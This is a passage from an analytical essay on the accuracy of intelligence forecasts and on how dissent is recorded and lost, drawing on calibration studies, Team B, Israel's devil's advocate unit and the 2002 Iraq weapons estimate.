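American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons varied much more in accuracy. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined 199 testable judgements from national estimates written between 1957 and 1966 and found that close to 80 percent were correct. Another 54 judgements were too vague to score. Most of the errors came early. According to the counts in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, analysts expressed complete certainty in 14 judgements in 1957 and 1958, but only 6 of the events occurred. From 1960 to 1966, they expressed complete certainty in 31 judgements, and 29 of the events occurred.

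The early estimates mostly erred by predicting too much proliferation, repeatedly expecting countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany to seek the bomb. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from these failures. Accuracy improved most for countries that had become intelligence targets in 1958. The appendix tests several other explanations, such as new satellites, staff turnover and vaguer wording, but none fits well. The share of vague judgements was slightly higher in the 1950s, and the new satellites mostly photographed other countries. Still, with only a few estimates to compare, it is hard to prove that learning was the cause.

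The worst results are for more recent American reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports that US analysts published between 2012 and 2014. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts read them and inferred a percentage for each forecast.

Of the 99 events, 18 happened. Of the 24 events whose inferred probability was between 60 and 80 percent, 8 happened. Of the 29 between 20 and 40 percent, one did. Stastny and Lehner describe this as overestimating how likely events were. Friedman summarises the same results as a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence, and both descriptions are correct. A reader who infers a 70 percent chance from a report is overconfident if such events happen a third of the time. A reader who infers a 30 percent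 chance is in effect 70 percent sure that the event will not happen, and so is underconfident if such events almost never happen.

Some of the error may come from how the five readers interpreted the reports. To get questions with clear answers, the researchers had to turn vague warnings into precise events. In an invented example that resembles the real ones, a warning that one group might confront another's militia becomes a question about whether fighting will kill at least 100 people within a week. Readers had to guess what the report implied about an event it never mentioned. Their answers differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader.

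*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019), a reply to the study, shows that the readers' own opinions probably affected the probabilities they inferred from the reports. The readers had given a personal forecast before opening each report, and these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the inferred ones. The personal forecasts were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.252. Mandel thinks it implausible that five outsiders knew more than the experts who wrote the reports, and more likely that the readers introduced errors when they inferred the probabilities. If so, the reports may have been more accurate than their scores suggest. But a minister also has to infer probabilities from words, and may do no better than these readers.

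### Why the results differ

An obvious difference is that the survey tested individuals, while the Canadian forecasts had been reviewed. A Canadian analyst's draft went to a manager and often to colleagues and other officials, any of whom could question a probability that looked too extreme. But review cannot be the whole explanation, because the American estimates of 1957 and the reports of 2012 to 2014 were also produced jointly, and their probabilities were poor.

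The difficulty of the questions also matters, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts and may have avoided numbers where they had little evidence. But easy questions don't explain their caution well, because Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. In the 2018 study, the forecasts among the key judgements were as good as the rest.

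Mandel and Barnes attribute the analysts' caution to fear of blame. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and they know a mistake can have serious consequences. Consistent with this, the Canadian team was more underconfident on matters that were more important to policymakers. Officials who took the survey did not have to worry about being blamed.

A more recent experiment complicates this account. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities, with nothing at stake. They expected the analysts to be overconfident without the fear of blame. The analysts were very overconfident when they had to give a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population, but the same analysts were underconfident when they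 judged which of two cities was larger. The underconfidence may simply be because the comparisons were easy, since the analysts got about 80 percent of them right before any training.

Fear of blame could also distort a forecast. Analysts who expect to be blamed for a false alarm will lower the probability of an attack, and those who expect to be blamed for a missed attack will raise it. Fear of missing an event might explain why so few of the events forecast in the American reports happened, although Stastny and Lehner did not test this.

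### Practice, feedback and training

Forecasters can be well calibrated on difficult political questions if they get regular feedback. The best evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The organisers chose questions whose outcomes they considered neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. According to Moore and colleagues, the volunteers were on average 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time.

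The volunteers did worse when they claimed certainty. Events they gave a 95 percent chance happened 90 percent of the time, but events they gave a 100 percent chance happened only 84 percent of the time. (Friedman, relying on an earlier paper from the project, gives 85 percent instead of 90 for the first group.) Volunteers who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably more accurate, so an adviser's claim to expertise is not enough reason to give their figure extra weight.

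The volunteers had several advantages over the officials in the survey. They could choose their questions, look things up and update their forecasts until a question closed. They also saw their Brier scores regularly. Some took an hour of online training at the start on using past cases, combining opinions and avoiding both overconfidence and excessive caution. Moore and colleagues assigned the training at random and found that it halved overconfidence over the following year. Among volunteers who worked alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

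It is less clear that training gives people a better sense of when they are right. Kelly and Mandel put their 70 analysts through a commercial calibration course of three to four hours. The course taught them to treat a probability as a bet and to imagine that their first answer was wrong, and it gave them feedback on several practice tests. Afterwards, the ranges they gave were wider and much better calibrated. But on the comparisons between cities, where they had already been too cautious, they became even more cautious.

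The analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence generally, whether or not that was needed. The two-minute warning in the survey seems to have had much the same effect. Friedman cites the Canadian course as evidence that training improves accuracy, but it did so only for the ranges. An agency should therefore find out whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it buys a course, because most courses assume they are overconfident.

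### How far to discount a stated probability

Friedman advises officials to treat "likely" as closer to 60 percent than to 90, and "unlikely" as closer to 40 percent than to 10, both in their own judgements and in advice from others. This rule is sensible for someone answering from memory in a meeting, but it would not work for every source. The table compares what happened after different groups gave a fairly high probability.

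| Source | Stated probability | How often it proved true |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' survey answers (Friedman) | 80% | 55% |
| US nuclear estimates, 1957–58 (Miller) | 75% | 35% (6 of 17) |
| US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 (Miller) | 75% | 76% (25 of 33) |
| US reports, 2012–14, as readers understood them (Stastny and Lehner) | 60–80% | 33% (8 of 24) |
| Tournament volunteers (Moore and colleagues) | 65% on average | 63% |
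| Canadian forecasts (Mandel and Barnes) | 75% | about 90% (estimated from their correction) |

Some of these counts are small, but the differences are too large to ignore. A reader who cut the Canadian team's 75 percent to 60 would have made it less accurate. The same cut would have improved the American estimates of 1957 and 1958 but worsened those of the 1960s, so even a correction based on one agency's own record can go out of date within a few years.

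The arithmetic of recalibration shows the problem more precisely. Mandel and Barnes corrected a stated probability f to a new value t with this formula:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

If a is above 1, the formula pushes probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent, and if a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50. The best value for the Canadian forecasts was 2.2, which turns 75 percent into about 92. To turn the surveyed officials' 90 percent into the 57 percent they achieved, a would have to be about 0.13.

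No value of a would correct the figures that readers took from the American reports. The formula always leaves 50 percent unchanged, but only 2 of the 22 events that readers put between 40 and 60 percent happened. The figures were too high throughout the middle of the scale, so pulling them towards 50 percent would often have made them worse. Of the events put at around 30 percent, one in 29 happened, and raising the figure to 40 percent would have increased the Brier score from about 0.10 to 0.17. Before discounting a warning, it therefore helps to ask how often events of that kind happen. Dramatic events are usually rare, and the probability in an overconfident warning about one should move towards that low rate.

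Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They also warn that small samples can produce a misleading correction, and that readers may already be making their own. If a minister has learned to raise a cautious team's figures, and the team starts adjusting them before publication, the minister will correct an error the team has already corrected unless somebody mentions the change.

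Most readers cannot look up how much to correct a forecast, because most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). A minister who hears that the chemical plant is 75 percent likely to make nerve agent can still ask whether the figure is one official's impression or a reviewed judgement, and what other explanations the analysts considered. The minister can also check whether the decision would change if the true chance were 35 or 90 percent.

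## How dissent is recorded and encouraged

A minister who asks what other explanations the analysts considered will learn little unless somebody has argued for one. Intelligence agencies have several ways to make sure somebody does. Some of these record existing disagreements in the written assessment, and others produce an opposing case when everyone seems to agree.

### Footnotes and dissenting text

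The oldest device is the footnote, in which an agency that rejects a judgement says what it believes instead. It takes little effort and helps readers see which judgements to question. Some dissents were more accurate than the majority view, as in American estimates of Soviet missile forces. In 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, while the Air Force, which usually dissented on the high side, forecast 600 to 900. The Soviet Union had 1,371, according to Raymond Garthoff's chapter in the CIA's history of its Soviet analysis, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In 1966 the Air Force also dissented mildly, judging correctly that the Soviets wanted at least as many missiles and bombers as the United States.

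A dissent is harder to weigh when the agency behind it has a stake in the answer. The Air Force had an interest in a large Soviet threat, and as early as 1958 it objected that nothing would lessen Moscow's drive for overpowering nuclear strength. In its dissent from a 1976 estimate, it wrote that the Soviets were making great strides towards military superiority, and readers could not easily tell whether it was responding to new evidence or repeating its usual view. The State Department dissented from the same estimate in the opposite direction, doubting that Soviet leaders saw winning a nuclear war as a practical aim. Later evidence has mostly supported the State Department's view.

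Where a dissent appears also matters. In separate views attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that for years the gloomier views had appeared only in "little footnotes". The 1976 estimate moved them into the main text. But *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) reports that the dissent on Soviet objectives in the introduction was nearly twice as long as the official view, and that readers had trouble telling the two apart.

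### Alternatives required of every analyst

A dissenting footnote appears only if an agency already disagrees. Directive 203 tries to cover cases where none does by telling analysts to identify and assess plausible alternatives to their own judgement, especially when the evidence is very uncertain or an unlikely event would do great harm. They should also name signs that would make an alternative more likely. An analyst who thinks the chemical plant across the border makes pesticide would also have to discuss whether it makes nerve agent, and might add that deliveries of protective suits would make this more likely. But an analyst can meet the rule with a weak alternative that nobody will take seriously.

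Agencies teach structured techniques partly to prevent this. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Guards at the chemical plant would not help the analyst choose, because a pesticide factory might have guards too. The technique is meant to stop people from collecting support for their first idea.

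*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on working British analysts. In an invented problem, they judged the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of the tribes and how common various traits were in each. The problem had correct answers, so the researchers could measure error directly. Analysts who had just learned the technique were better at judging which information was useful than colleagues who used no particular method, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and were also further from adding up properly.

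Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the technique or not, and coded their written notes to see how they reasoned. Those who used it skipped some of the steps. Evidence was mixed on whether it reduced the habit of favouring one's first idea, and it may have made judgements less consistent.

One weakness is that the table has no obvious place to record how common each explanation is to begin with. Neither trial tested whether the technique serves its other purpose, letting a colleague see and challenge the reasoning. On this evidence, an agency might keep the table as a record for reviewers, but it shouldn't expect the table to improve its probability estimates.

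### Team B

A rival team is made up of people who believe the opposing case they argue. The main example began with the missile forecasts of the 1960s. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business leaders, retired officers and other prominent outsiders, thought the estimates were still too complacent. It proposed that outside experts study the same secret evidence to see whether they reached the same conclusions.

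William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, and the agency reviewed ten years of its own estimates instead. The reviewers found that analysts had been good at spotting new weapons but had failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build up their forces. The board's executive secretary thought the review was damning beyond argument, but George Carver, a senior CIA official, thought it refuted the board's case. In May 1976 Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the experiment.

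Rovner thinks electoral politics explains the timing. President Ford had set the idea aside in 1975, when détente, his policy of easing tensions with Moscow, was popular. By the following spring, Ronald Reagan was attacking détente and winning Republican primaries against him. Rovner found no evidence that the White House told anyone what to write, but it let in people whose views it already knew.

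There were three outside teams. Two dealt with Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and the third, which people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the third team. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls asking officials whether his team should judge between competing views or argue for one. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. He took only two names from the CIA's list of candidates and proposed the other members himself. They included the arms control expert Paul Nitze, the former DIA director Daniel Graham and a young official named Paul Wolfowitz.

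According to the report's introduction, which the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted in *From the Archives* (2025), the team was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied. Nobody set up a team to examine the case that those aims were less ambitious.

Team B accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. US strategy rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can win a nuclear war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. According to Team B, the Soviets rejected this idea and saw nuclear weapons as a way to win. It warned that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly. Team B even treated missing evidence as a warning. There was no sign that the Soviets could detect submarines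 without using sound, so it suggested that they might already have secretly deployed a system that did.

The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November 1976. The agency sent junior analysts to argue against generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes recalled that a Team B member's question left the first analyst speechless. Richard Lehman, a senior intelligence officer, later called Team B "a team of howling right-wingers" and thought Pipes's speech sounded good but was full of nonsense. The result of such a debate depends at least as much on the speakers' rank and eloquence as on the evidence.

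Later evidence strongly contradicted Team B's assessment. Team B forecast that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It expected a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It also denied that the needs of the civilian economy were restraining the Soviet build-up, although Moscow had just slowed the growth of its military spending. Using documents from Soviet archives, Podvig (2008) concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that Soviet missiles could not have carried out a successful first strike and that Moscow probably never sought that ability.

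The evidence on Soviet doctrine is more mixed. In interviews that the National Security Archive published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials said that their leaders understood nuclear war would be a catastrophe but supported preparations to fight one anyway. Team B was right to take those preparations seriously, but it mistakenly inferred from them that the leaders expected to win.

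Its defenders make a better case for its method than for its conclusions. The official estimates had been too low for years, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it made sense to pick critics who disagreed with them. After the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, when the estimates had been too high, he would have picked sceptics of the Soviet threat. He also thought that outsiders force committees to face weaknesses in arguments they have grown comfortable with. The Senate committee criticised Pipes's team for its attention to old estimates, but Pipes argued that a new estimate would be of little use if the CIA then went back to its old methods.

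Senator Gary Hart replied that the exercise was camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the official estimate than the CIA did. The Senate committee accepted the idea of outside review and praised the two technical teams, where there was a real exchange of views. But it found that the choice of members had decided the third team's conclusions in advance, and it recommended panels with a wider range of views. The committee declined to say whose estimate was correct. Wallop thought this was absurd, because an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

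Accounts differ even on how much Team B affected the official estimate. Rovner thinks the effect was dramatic and blames Team B for later overestimates of Soviet warheads. Garthoff, in his CIA chapter, calls the direct effect small and attributes most of the later changes to new evidence. Pipes was astonished to hear the official team present conclusions close to his own, and suspected that Bush had intervened.

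Moynihan proposed judging each side by how well it predicted and explained events. The official estimates of the 1960s failed that test, and so did Team B, whose brief allowed it to correct only underestimates of the Soviet threat. Readers in 1976 could choose only between an assessment that the Soviet Union was strong and one that it was even stronger. Garthoff wishes there had also been a more imaginative "Team C", since ten years later a weakening Soviet Union was offering to disarm.

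### Israel's appointed critics

An appointed devil's advocate is a permanent version of the same idea and takes far fewer resources. Israel created a unit for this after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Yom Kippur in October 1973. A commission of inquiry under the judge Shimon Agranat blamed, among other things, a fixed belief in military intelligence that Egypt would not go to war. According to Al Majalla, military intelligence set up the unit in 1974 to check and contradict the work of its other branches. Its nickname is *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true".

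The reforms also gave Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services their own analysts, who could report directly to political leaders. Bar (2024) argues in *7 October* that the services drifted back to consensus over the years. The critics' unit lost officers, and its commander's rank fell. By 2023 it had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

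The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report based on a letter the unit's head wrote in December 2023. The prevailing view that September was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. On 21 and 26 September he sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made the same case at two meetings, on 26 and 27 September. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people.

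Junior staff had more concrete evidence. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale raid, which Israel called "Jericho Wall". According to Lawfare, a young non-commissioned officer wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. Women who watched the border for the army reported attempts to disable cameras, and soldiers saw fighters practise blowing up a mock fence, according to *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses* in The Conversation.

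Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit, known as V, wrote to senior officers that the plan was no longer only on paper. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell (2024) quote a lieutenant colonel's response to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." They blame a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, particularly from women, and the lack of a formal process for including dissenting views in assessments.

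The army has largely accepted that it failed. Ten days after the attack, the head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, took full responsibility for the lack of warning. The army's own inquiries, released in February 2025, found that officers had known of the plan but considered it unrealistic. Later that year a new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed outside experts to examine why the army had not acted on its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*.

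Accounts of who warned whom may be unreliable, because much of the story comes from leaks and from people who were proved right. An Israeli broadcaster also reported that the signals unit had failed to draw clear conclusions, and it is not known how many equally worried messages officers had received in quieter years. Still, too many separate people raised the alarm for hindsight to explain the whole story.

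As reported, the unit's head could reach everyone who mattered but argued from regional politics and described no particular attack, while V and the border observers could describe the attack but sent their reports to superiors who could dismiss them. A critics' unit with more staff might have combined both kinds of warning.

Even that may not have been enough, because Israel's political leaders shared the mistaken belief. Stein (2024) argues that such surprises also depend on leaders' worldviews and the political priorities these produce. Israel's leaders believed that Hamas was content to govern Gaza. They had moved intelligence resources to Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank, and a critic inside military intelligence had no power to reverse that decision.

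### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments suggest another reason why people ignore a devil's advocate. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), small groups discussed a problem with one member who opposed the majority. In some groups this member sincerely held the minority view, and in others the member was openly playing a part. People came up with more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after role-playing, even when the role-player was known to agree with the assigned position.

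*Improving decision making by means of dissent* (2001) reports a related experiment in which Nemeth and other colleagues examined what people thought after hearing the objections. An assigned critic tended to make them think of more reasons for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had now considered the other side.

Readers also have a logical reason to give an assigned objection less weight. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 assessments are wrong. If an appointed critic objects to all 1,000, readers learn nothing from the fact that he objected, and the chance of error stays at 10 percent. Suppose instead that a colleague objects only when she is worried, which happens with half of the wrong assessments and one in twenty of the sound ones. She will object to 50 wrong assessments and 45 sound ones, so when she objects, the chance of error is 53 percent. The appointed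 critic's objection is useful only for its reasons, and a busy reader may never get to them. An agency could help by letting its critics choose their cases and by marking the objections they believe in. The head of the Israeli unit made his case four times in a week, and his readers might have inferred from this that he meant it.

The experiments are limited because the participants were not intelligence officers and didn't have to weigh an objection from someone far below them in rank. V's complete sincerity did not help.

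### Red teams and the ombudsman

A red team either plays the adversary or re-examines the evidence without having worked on the original assessment. In 2011, one re-examined the evidence on bin Laden's hiding place. Playing the adversary can reveal an attack that nobody has thought of, if the players know the adversary well enough not to assume it thinks as they do. It would have added little in Israel, where officers had the enemy's plan and did not believe it. Re-examining the evidence is more useful in such cases, but the findings have to reach someone who can overrule the people who dismissed the plan.

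Analysts may also be afraid to object, a problem an ombudsman can help with. The American reforms of 2004 created one to hear complaints of bias or political pressure, so that analysts would not have to complain to the boss who was applying it. Curlee criticizes the design because the ombudsman works inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and reports up a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure. She proposes giving the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general and a direct line to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence, and requiring written notice to Congress before the ombudsman can be removed. Such changes would matter most when analysts fear for their jobs, as many have since the dismissals of 2025. But an ombudsman can only protect dissenters and cannot make a minister read their dissent.

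### One view or several

Hart wanted estimates to remain the intelligence director's own best judgement of what was likely, without giving worst cases too much weight. A president has to choose one policy, so a single agreed view is easier to use. It also spares readers from having to judge between specialists on a subject they may barely know.

Wallop wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence. He suspected that agencies seek consensus so that, whatever happens, they can point to a paragraph where they predicted it. A joint view can also hide how much the agencies disagree, just as "about fifty-fifty" could hide the split over the chemical plant.

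A list of dissents has the opposite fault, because it lets readers choose the one they like. In the Tren de Aragua case, a supporter of the White House's position could quote the FBI's partial dissent and leave out why most other agencies discounted its evidence.

In 1978 the Senate committee wanted estimates to express disagreements openly and to give the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each reading. For the chemical plant, the agencies could jointly report a probability of 70 percent and add that military intelligence puts it at 20 because it thinks the defector is lying. They could also report that the other agencies would put it at 30 without the defector's account. A minister who prefers the lower figure then has to take a position on whether the defector is lying, which the agencies can try to find out.

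## Where doubts are lost before they reach the decision-maker

Ministers can't ask whether the defector from the chemical plant is lying unless someone has told them that the agencies disagree about it. A doubt may appear in the file, and even in the draft, but not in the page or conversation from which a minister learns about the plant.

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon named one way doubts are lost, *uncertainty absorption*. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person cannot check the reasoning and has to trust whoever did it. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, and governments could not work without it, since no president can read every intercepted call.

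Suppose a case officer reports that a former employee says the plant makes nerve agent, and that this person wants asylum and left before production began. Each later writer makes a small cut that is easy to defend. An analyst's draft reads "according to a former employee, the plant makes nerve agent". This becomes "reporting indicates that the plant makes nerve agent" in the joint assessment and "the plant makes nerve agent" in the one-page summary.

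A caveat can easily be lost when a report passes through several people, even if each of them usually keeps it. If five people in turn each keep it 80 percent of the time, it reaches the decision-maker about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If each kept it 95 percent of the time, it would get through 77 percent of the time. At the 80 percent rate, adding a second, separate route with five steps would raise the chance that the caveat arrives by at least one route from 33 to 55 percent. These figures assume that people act independently, but colleagues who share an assumption tend to drop the same doubts.

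The US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons is unusually well documented because two official inquiries traced its judgements back to the original reports. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, published its *Case Study* in 2005. According to the estimate, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt after 1991 to revive the nuclear programme. Neither inquiry found that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, although the Senate committee's Democrats disputed this, according to the Los Angeles Times'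 *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

### The source report

Most of the evidence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him would not let the Americans do so. It passed his statements to the DIA's human intelligence branch, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

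The branch never tried to check whether Curveball was telling the truth. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the branch was just a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated if analysts believed the information. But analysts can judge whether a story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in the source's position, not find out from their desks whether he was ever in the places he describes.

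The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that mobile factories like those he described could work. Most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable, and the estimate did not mention that no American agency had been able to question him.

CIA officers knew of other reasons to doubt Curveball. In May 2000 an official on loan from the Defense Department met him for a medical check and noticed that he seemed hung over. He also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had told the Americans that he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Two foreign services had also pointed out in 2001 that satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that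 his mobile factories supposedly used. CIA analysts discounted this, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

Secrecy kept most of these warnings inside the CIA. The agency restricts details about its sources to protect them, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most biological weapons analysts outside the CIA reviewed the estimate without having seen the cables about Curveball's reliability. The committee thought the CIA withheld too much of this information, although wider access does risk exposing an agent.

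Poor record-keeping can have the same effect. A source connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, also reported that Iraq had mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service judged that he was making things up, and in May 2002 the DIA sent out a notice warning of this. But it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts who found the report had to remember the notice and realise that it applied to him. By July they were using his information again. It went into the October estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

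### Old conclusions in new drafts

Assessments of Iraq's biological weapons became firmer while the main source stayed the same. In December 2000 the agencies attributed the claim that Iraq had produced biological agents to "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm it. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysis centre judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the ability to make such agents in mobile units. A few days later the estimate expressed "high confidence", a term it did not define, that Iraq had biological weapons.

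Three other sources had seemed to support Curveball, but each had supplied only one report on mobile facilities, and one of the three was the man from the exile group. The estimate attributed its judgement to "multiple sensitive sources". This was literally true, but it hid the fact that almost all the detail came from Curveball.

The Senate committee called building on old judgements without their doubts "layering", and the clearest example concerns chemical weapons. The estimate judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and might have as much as 500 tonnes of them, much of it added in the past year. That judgement rested largely on an earlier assessment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002. The earlier assessment rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

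If analysts had thought each of these three steps 70 percent likely, provided that the step before it was right, the chance that all three were right would have been only 0.7³, or 34 percent. (The chance that Iraq was making chemical weapons could have been higher, since it might have been making them even if the truck meant nothing.) An analyst who treated the first two steps as settled would report 70 percent. The committee accepts that analysts have to build on earlier work, but complains that readers of the estimate could not tell how little evidence the chain of judgments rested on.

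### Agreement between the agencies

The dispute over the aluminium tubes began in the spring of 2001, when the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy them. CIA analysts thought they were for uranium centrifuges. The Army's experts on conventional weapons strengthened that view by wrongly judging that the tubes were poor material for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were badly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with Energy.

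The CIA made little use of Energy's expertise. When it paid for tests on the tubes, it did not invite the department to take part. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the committee's staff. The CIA did tell senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, but added that everyone accepted that the tubes *could* work in centrifuges. A 2002 CIA paper attributed the rocket explanation to "some" in the intelligence agencies and then cited the Army's experts against it. Readers were not told that the nuclear specialists disagreed with the CIA.

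The October estimate named Energy and INR as dissenters on the tubes. But it attributed the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme to "most agencies", which hid those agencies' disagreement about the evidence. The CIA and the DIA relied on the tubes and would not have reached this conclusion from the other evidence alone. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but was persuaded by the rest, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together. If each side was right to doubt the other's reasons, the evidence did not support the conclusion they shared. INR, the only agency to dissent on the nuclear programme as a whole, doubted both sets of reasons.

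Counting how many agencies took each side also gave a misleading picture of their expertise. The National Security Agency and the satellite imagery agency sided with the CIA on the tubes, but they mainly collect intelligence and do not weigh evidence of every kind. The four agencies that do split two to two on the tubes and three to one on the nuclear programme.

Haste made such problems harder to bring out. The agencies held one very long meeting instead of several rounds of discussion. A committee of nuclear specialists from across the agencies did not meet to discuss the tubes, despite several attempts to arrange a meeting. An INR analyst disagreed with the judgement that Iraq was probably developing drones to spread biological agents, but did not join the Air Force's dissent. He told the Senate committee that this was "probably an example of the speed of the process".

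Agencies were also reluctant to dissent. The WMD Commission quotes a Department of Energy analyst who denied any political pressure but said that his department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Still, both inquiries doubted that more time would have changed the main conclusions, and most of the analysts agreed.

### The key judgements and the president's page

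The estimate ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length. The WMD Commission thought this encouraged readers to stop after the key judgements and to assume that plenty of evidence supported them.

The estimate's key judgements stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", though the main text was more careful. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that "we assess that Baghdad has" would have been more accurate, and a CIA chemical weapons analyst would have preferred "we judge that". An INR analyst blamed the rush for the mismatch. The commission also found that some qualifiers dropped out of the key judgements when officials tried to match the estimate with a public paper they were already preparing on the same subject.

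One caveat survived in the key judgements but was misleading. The agencies warned that they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" because Iraq was hiding so much, which implied that there were even more weapons than they had found. They did not explain that they lacked the information to tell a hidden programme from one that had stopped.

The dissents on the nuclear programme were better preserved than the qualifiers. The key judgements included Energy's view of the tubes and a box with INR's reasons for doubting that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Anyone who read the judgements to the end could have learned of both disputes.

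President George W. Bush also received a one-page summary of the estimate. According to the commission, it included INR's judgement that the evidence indicated "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". It reportedly mentioned the dispute over the tubes too. Since even this summary included an important doubt, length limits alone cannot explain why longer documents left doubts out. The summary does not show how much of it Bush took in, or what his advisers told him about it.

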